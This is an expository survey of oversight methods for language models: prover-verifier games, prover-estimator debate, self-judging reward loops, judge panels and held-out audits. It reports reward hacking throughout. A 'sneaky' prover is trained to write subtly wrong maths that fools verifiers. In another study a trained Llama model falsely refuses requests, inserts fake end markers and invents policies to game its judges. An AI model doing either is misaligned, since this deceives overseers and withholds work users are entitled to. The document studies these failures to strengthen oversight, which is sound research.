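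A developer could also estimate how far each finished argument falls short of the best case for its side by asking an expert or a stronger model to improve it without inventing anything. Suppose the judge scores answer a at 0.70 after reading both original arguments. Improving only the case for a raises this to 0.72, while improving only the case for b lowers it to 0.50. The model apparently left much more out of the case for b, so the original verdict was too favourable to a. The developer can make this comparison without knowing which answer is true. But the improver can miss the same arguments as the model, particularly if it is a similar model, so small changes on both sides would not prove that the original arguments were the best available.

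## Two designs from proof theory: a deliberately misleading prover and a probability estimator

Developers who can't guarantee that both sides argue equally well can change the rules of the game. Two designs do this with ideas from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory about how a weak checker can verify claims made by a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Both designs call the answerer the prover. In prover-verifier games, trainers repeatedly retrain the judge on wrong solutions written to fool it. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

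### Paying a prover to mislead

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted models to write solutions that people can easily check, a property they call legibility. Rewarding only correct answers did not achieve this. A model from the GPT-4 family trained that way on grade-school maths problems got more answers right, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

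In the game, a large prover writes solutions and a small verifier acts as the judge and scores them. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Both roles earn reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

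For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the trainers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1. For one that scores above average, the reward is the difference if the solution suits the role and minus the difference if it doesn't. The table uses invented scores for an example in which both roles produced the same four solutions.

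| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, an unconvincing correct solution gets a lower reward than a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to prioritize being convincing over fitting the role.

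In each round, the trainers first train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Then they train a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier, on different problems. In the main runs, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Only the collected solutions carry over to the next round.

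Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy because the verifier reads one solution at a time. The verifier encounters the opposing case through its training data, whereas a both-sides check shows the judge that case each time.

### Why retraining helps, and what it requires

A trick that fools a frozen judge keeps working. In this game, the trainers label the solutions containing the trick as wrong and train the next verifier on them. The trick then stops earning reward, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

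The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. To check whether this was a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of them fooled, within 8,000 steps, a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attackers until round four.

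The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales is mostly speculation about the seller's motives, with hardly any calculation. A later one, about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, is tidy except that it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up gives four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 when the correct amount is $75.

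When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a similar prover can predict its mistakes more easily.

Retraining the verifier works against Goodharting here because the trainers know the correct answers, so they can teach it to reject solutions that are convincing but wrong. If they relied on the current verifier's verdicts instead, they would label a successful trick as correct and teach the next verifier to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other work, but they used only one dataset and did not test this.

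The sneaky role's contribution is less clear. In another version, the researchers gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier on the prover's correct and wrong solutions. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each round, so retraining alone made the verifier more robust. People did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, but that result comes from a small pilot study with design flaws.

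### The human test and the lost accuracy

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. The sample had balanced numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions. So writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to judge, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

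The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to judge is weaker. It comes from the pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

The helpful prover also became more accurate, but OpenAI reports that it gained only half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem and training another to explain the solution.

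In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with smaller models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver for correctness and kept it fixed. A translator then rewrote each solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

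| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The second and third rows nearly match because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, as its reward required. This shows that translation need not reduce accuracy, but it does not show that translation makes solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human study and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They also acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

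Separating the roles also forces the faithful translator to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which happens on 43% of the problems. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making these wrong answers especially convincing, but applying that penalty also requires the ground truth.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A verifier can read a whole solution to a school maths problem but not every step of a very large argument, so debate relies on the opponent to point out the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano tested this in *Debate update* with human debaters and physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

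Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can split each range repeatedly, and almost every small range the judge checks will contain no factor.

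Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After ten such steps, the chance that every subclaim is false is about one in a thousand. The debater has probably reached a true statement by then, so the flaw lies in one of the steps between that statement and the answer, and neither side knows which.

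An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a random check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. To tell the two arguments apart, the judge would have to check most of the steps, which debate is meant to avoid.

### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game in which the opponent can win without locating the flaw. The opponent is an estimator, which only assigns probabilities. The game goes as follows:

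1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger on average if the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
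4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compare the result with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains the difference if it predicted the direction correctly and loses it if it predicted the wrong one. The estimator gets the opposite reward.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the game repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the implied probability.

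On average, the reward in a round is

weight × direction × (new probability − earlier probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims then imply 0.8, the prover earns 0.5 times the weight. If they imply 0.3 again, it earns nothing. An estimator that keeps its figures consistently wrong will eventually face the human verdict, where the weight is greatest.

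Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its estimate that the whole claim is false, so the prover gains nothing in that round. Each subclaim then has a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and challenges 0.9 as too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once. These average to zero, so the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

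The estimator has to describe the subclaims jointly for this to work. Ten independent subclaims with a probability of 0.9 each would all be true about 35% of the time. The prover could then say that the estimate of zero for the whole claim was too low and collect 0.35.

### When an honest prover can win

An honest prover needs an argument that holds despite small errors in the estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q, because an error in any step makes it fail.

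The weight grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the estimator does not benefit from lying. Understating a true answer gains it a little in the first step, but against a prover that always answers correctly, it eventually loses at least ρ times as much. If the argument is less stable than the rules assume, the estimator can defeat an honest prover by spreading a large error over many subclaims, each only slightly wrong. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, including delicate mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and using the game for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

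Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If an opponent in ordinary debate picks one of ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds, catching a single hidden flaw takes about 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training should in theory get a useful signal after on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates.

The main theorem is that the prover answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing its strategy. The theorem requires that the prover can solve the subclaims in a stable argument for nearly every question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem false, and the July 2026 version corrects the mistake.

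Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could recognize failed training without knowing the correct answers, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known threshold. But a reward above the threshold is reassuring only if the estimator performs well, because a weak estimator would let a dishonest prover receive an equally high reward.

### Training the game with language models

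The theorem establishes that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent using the true answers at each step, so the paper acknowledges that the procedure "cannot be run". The proof's limit on the estimator's size also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to play the game's prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked the final subclaims several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

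The researchers changed the estimator's reward from the opposite of the prover's reward to a Brier score for each subclaim, training it directly on the larger models' labels. They rewarded the prover for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities and for arguments that led to correct answers. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to each version of the prover, as recommended in the theory.

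| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement |
| The prover learns to exploit errors in the estimates | It barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative |
| Subclaims form a stable argument | They drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
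| The final judgement is reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not match what gradient training can learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. The second conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The smallest prover received about 20 updates over at most 100 iterations, so it may have changed little because it had hardly been trained. Its lack of change is also hard to reconcile with their statement that agents learned to exploit the estimator. The debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the game defeats obfuscated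 arguments.

The results do show that a guarantee about ideal play is little help in predicting what training will reach. Gradient training changes each player in small steps, based on differences in reward among that player's own samples. If the prover rarely writes a coherent set of subclaims, training has few good arguments to reinforce, even if those arguments would win.

Prover-verifier games are a second example. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier would be reliable at equilibrium if a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward they used in their main runs breaks this rule, as the table of invented scores shows. They also tried a reward that follows the rule, but training went worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers kept writing in such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart, so the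 verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the mistakes. With the rule-breaking reward, the styles became nearly indistinguishable by the last round. The researchers may not have found the best settings for the alternative, but someone choosing by the theorem alone would have picked the reward that did worse.

Guan and Hou propose building up the estimator's game in stages. Developers would first make sure the final judgements are consistent and the subclaims coherent, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate on new subclaims. After that, they would train both players together, and add arguments with hidden flaws once the joint training was stable.

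## A judge that must answer first: a check without an opponent

An opponent gives the judge something to compare an answer with, but a judge could also get this by solving the problem itself. Zhou tests that idea in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, after examining what kind of mistake gets past a judge with no answer key. A better prompt or a second judge might catch mistakes that rely on surface tricks such as length and emphasis, but other judges are likely to accept mistakes that are simply plausible.

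### Models trained on their own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as both answerer and judge. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained the model to favour the accepted answers over the rejected ones. Zhou did two rounds of this and repeated the whole experiment three times. The answerer had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to work on.

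On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. To check that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou had the original model judge a smaller sample of wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but had wrong arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded matches with the known answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed about the same during training and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

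Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in training. The last row is for a panel of the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Lead of correct answers, before | Lead of correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
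| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Unanimous panel | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers. The lead, T − F, is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. By this measure, the Llama judge was no more resistant than the others, because it accepted fewer wrong answers but also only about 65% of the correct ones.

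### How large the gap can get

Let c be the answerer's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and N its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers it doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones it mistakenly accepts:

pass rate = c(1 − N) + (1 − c)F

Subtracting c from both sides gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − c)F − cN

Before training, the published rates were c = 0.209, F = 0.651 and N = 0.036, so the gap was

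0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

The judge was therefore already overrating the model badly before training, and training raised the gap from 0.51 to about 0.74. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − c, or 0.791 here, when the judge accepts everything (F = 1 and N = 0). Training took the gap from 64% of that maximum to 93%.

Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but it follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 1. The experiments can only show how close training comes to it:

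| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With normal reasoning, the gap was less than an eighth as large, mostly because the answerer gave far fewer wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of those wrong answers, so normal reasoning helps only while the questions are easy enough for the answerer. On recent programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could reason at length was right about 30% of the time, and its own verdicts overstated its accuracy by 0.275 before any training. When Zhou picked the program that this judge rated highest out of sixteen, the gap rose to 0.588.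 The chosen programs passed the hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

The formula is less useful as a forecast, because training can lower accuracy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* describes a follow-up in which small Qwen2.5 models wrote out their solutions to the same kind of maths problem. One model started at 33% accuracy, so the formula would put the largest possible gap at 0.67. After 150 training steps against a judge with 1 billion parameters, the model's accuracy was 2% and the judge accepted nearly everything, which made the gap about 0.98.

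Held-out accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the follow-up's twelve pairings of answerer and judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter answerer gained 5.4 points when it was rewarded for matching known answers instead, so the judges probably limited its improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter answerer made no detectable gain even with this reward. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges accepted fewer mistakes. By the end of training, judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller answerer's mistakes.

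### Why a panel shares the mistakes

If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, a panel that requires unanimity accepts only 12.5%. But suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, while the other half look odd and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge still accepts half overall, but the panel now accepts

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36%

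If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them. These numbers are invented, but Zhou measured the same effect. After training, the real panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than its strictest member accepted alone. Independent judges with the acceptance rates in the table above would have accepted 47%. Majority voting has the same weakness. When wrong answers become more plausible, they pass at least as often as before under any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer can't cause its rejection.

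Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges share mistakes even when nobody has trained a model to exploit them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

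n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. The figure measures how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In this case the majority was right 93% of the time, hardly better than its members.

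Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs of Gemini models. Frontier models were much less correlated with small open models (0.07), but adding small models to a frontier panel adds less accurate votes.

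A judge from another model family is still useful for catching ordinary mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models were more useful for checking other families' solutions than their own. The benefit shrank as the solver and the checker became more alike. But nobody had optimized those solutions to pass a judge, and a judge that is independent on ordinary mistakes may not be independent on the ones that training selects. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring shared errors on outputs that the optimized model can produce.

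### Committing to an answer first

Zhou reduced the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2% on a sample of 128 questions by requiring it to answer first, even though it could see the candidate answer the whole time. The judge had to write "My answer:" and a definite result before making any comparison, and the check accepted the candidate answer only if the two matched. When Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

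If a judge really does work independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate can therefore be no higher than its own error rate on those questions:

F ≤ 1 − s

where s is the share of them that the judge solves. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it reasoned, so F should have been at most about 7%. The 71.9% under the first prompt is ten times as high, which means that the candidate answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution. A Llama judge also improved when it had to commit first. Its acceptance rate for correct answers had been only 8 points above its rate for wrong ones, and the lead grew to 91 points.

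Zhou attributes the improvement solely to making the judge commit to an answer first, but extra thinking may have contributed. In later runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Lee's experiment with repeated questions showed how much a larger allowance can help a small Qwen model even without a useful objection. Giving both judges the same allowance would show how much of the improvement comes from committing first.

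For training, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer, and the candidate earned the reward if it matched the judge's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Zhou also trained Gemma-3-12B as the answerer. When Gemma judged its own answers, its pass rate rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently and supplied the reward, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs.

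The answerers did not get better at maths under the new reward either. The training was short, with at most 96 updates per round, and even rewarding the known answers added only three points. The experiments therefore show that this reward is hard to fool, but they do not yet show that a model can learn much from it.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

In the maths experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the answerer, with its reasoning switched off, only 21%. A supervisor of a stronger AI would be in the opposite position. Zhou's programming test gives some idea of what happens then. The judge again picked the best of sixteen programs, with and without committing to its own solution first:

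| Judge | Gap without committing | Gap after committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Having to answer first made the smallest judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved but still overrated the programs considerably. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better, with a gap of 0.225.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar threshold when eleven judge models were given their own earlier answers as a reference. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, the reference helped only the judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between tasks. They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two don't match.

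In training, such rejections would teach the answerer to copy the judge. Suppose a judge solves 60% of the questions and gives the same wrong answer to each of the others every time. An answerer that is always right earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that copies all of the judge's answers earns 1.0. If the judge's mistakes varied from one attempt to the next, copying them would earn less, but correct answers to questions the judge can't solve would still earn nothing.

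This limit would matter in a case like Google DeepMind's debate experiment, where the judge could solve about 67% of the questions and the answerer trained with a critic reached 74.7%. Rewarding that answerer for matching the judge's own answers might have lowered its accuracy toward 67%, although nobody has tried it. Debate is meant to avoid this limit because the judge only has to check the disputed step. Zhou did not test debate and describes it as a separate, complementary method.

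### Judges that reason about open-ended work

Matching also requires an answer that a program can compare, which an essay doesn't have. For essays and similar work, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit in advance to a list of criteria or a set of tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from March 2026, had already tried something close to this. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale treated the scores of a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, then trained other models against the judges.

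In one test, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used them to score responses without reasoning first. Models trained against this judge hacked it, as models had hacked similar judges without criteria. Before that training, the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A smaller judge that reasoned first had an agreement of 89.3, yet models trained against it earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b. A developer could not have told from these agreement figures alone which judge would fail.

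The scores of the models trained against reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then jumped. When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to get high marks by refusing requests rather than by writing well. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

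The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 judges the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, by comparing each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model scored 89.6% on that section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and models trained from two other starting points did not match its benchmark results.

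Using a judge that compared responses in pairs did not prevent the deception. Another Llama model, trained against such a judge, learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these as the user's own. The Llama model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

The reasoning judges may have shared some of gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, because Liu and colleagues had trained them to imitate its written reasoning as well as its scores. When they trained reasoning judges without that step, the models learned to score well with those judges but not with gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning also meant that judging took a lot of computing power. The judges ran for about 120 hours on 32 graphics processors, as many as the training itself used. Comparing responses in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

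### Keeping one check out of training

A comparison with known answers, hidden from both the judge and the training process, showed Zhou that the self-trained model was not improving. Such an audit can be small. With 128 questions, a developer can measure an accuracy of 20% to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap of 70 points but not one of 5.

A check kept out of the reward can still fail if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. When Zhou trained against the panel, Qwen3-14B had no influence on the reward but still came to accept far more wrong answers. GPT-4.1 also had no influence on the reward in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but they discovered the refusals by reading the responses. A useful audit needs a different source of information, such as known answers, tests that run the program, or an expert with enough time to check the work.

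*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains with a calculation why developers should also avoid rewarding models for passing the audit. Suppose only 10% of training attempts produce a good model, and the audit passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the developer rewards passing the audit, and a bad model needs only a slight change to pass. Nearly all the bad models then learn to pass, so the chance that a passing model is good falls back to about 10%.

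If developers run the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, the 50% still holds, but they need between five and six attempts on average to get one pass. Using the results to decide what to try next weakens the test somewhat, though the post argues that it does much less damage than training on the test directly.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that rewarding a check can still be worthwhile if it makes good models more common. In the same example, if the reward raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% from testing at the end, even if the test no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. The developer would need another measurement to learn that the share had risen.

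The same applies to a judge that answers first. If its verdict is the reward, a high match rate can mean either that the answerer is right or that it has learned the judge's mistakes. In the invented example above, the answerer that copied the judge matched it every time but was right only 60% of the time. To tell which explanation holds, the developer would have to compare the answerer's answers with solutions that the judge did not write.
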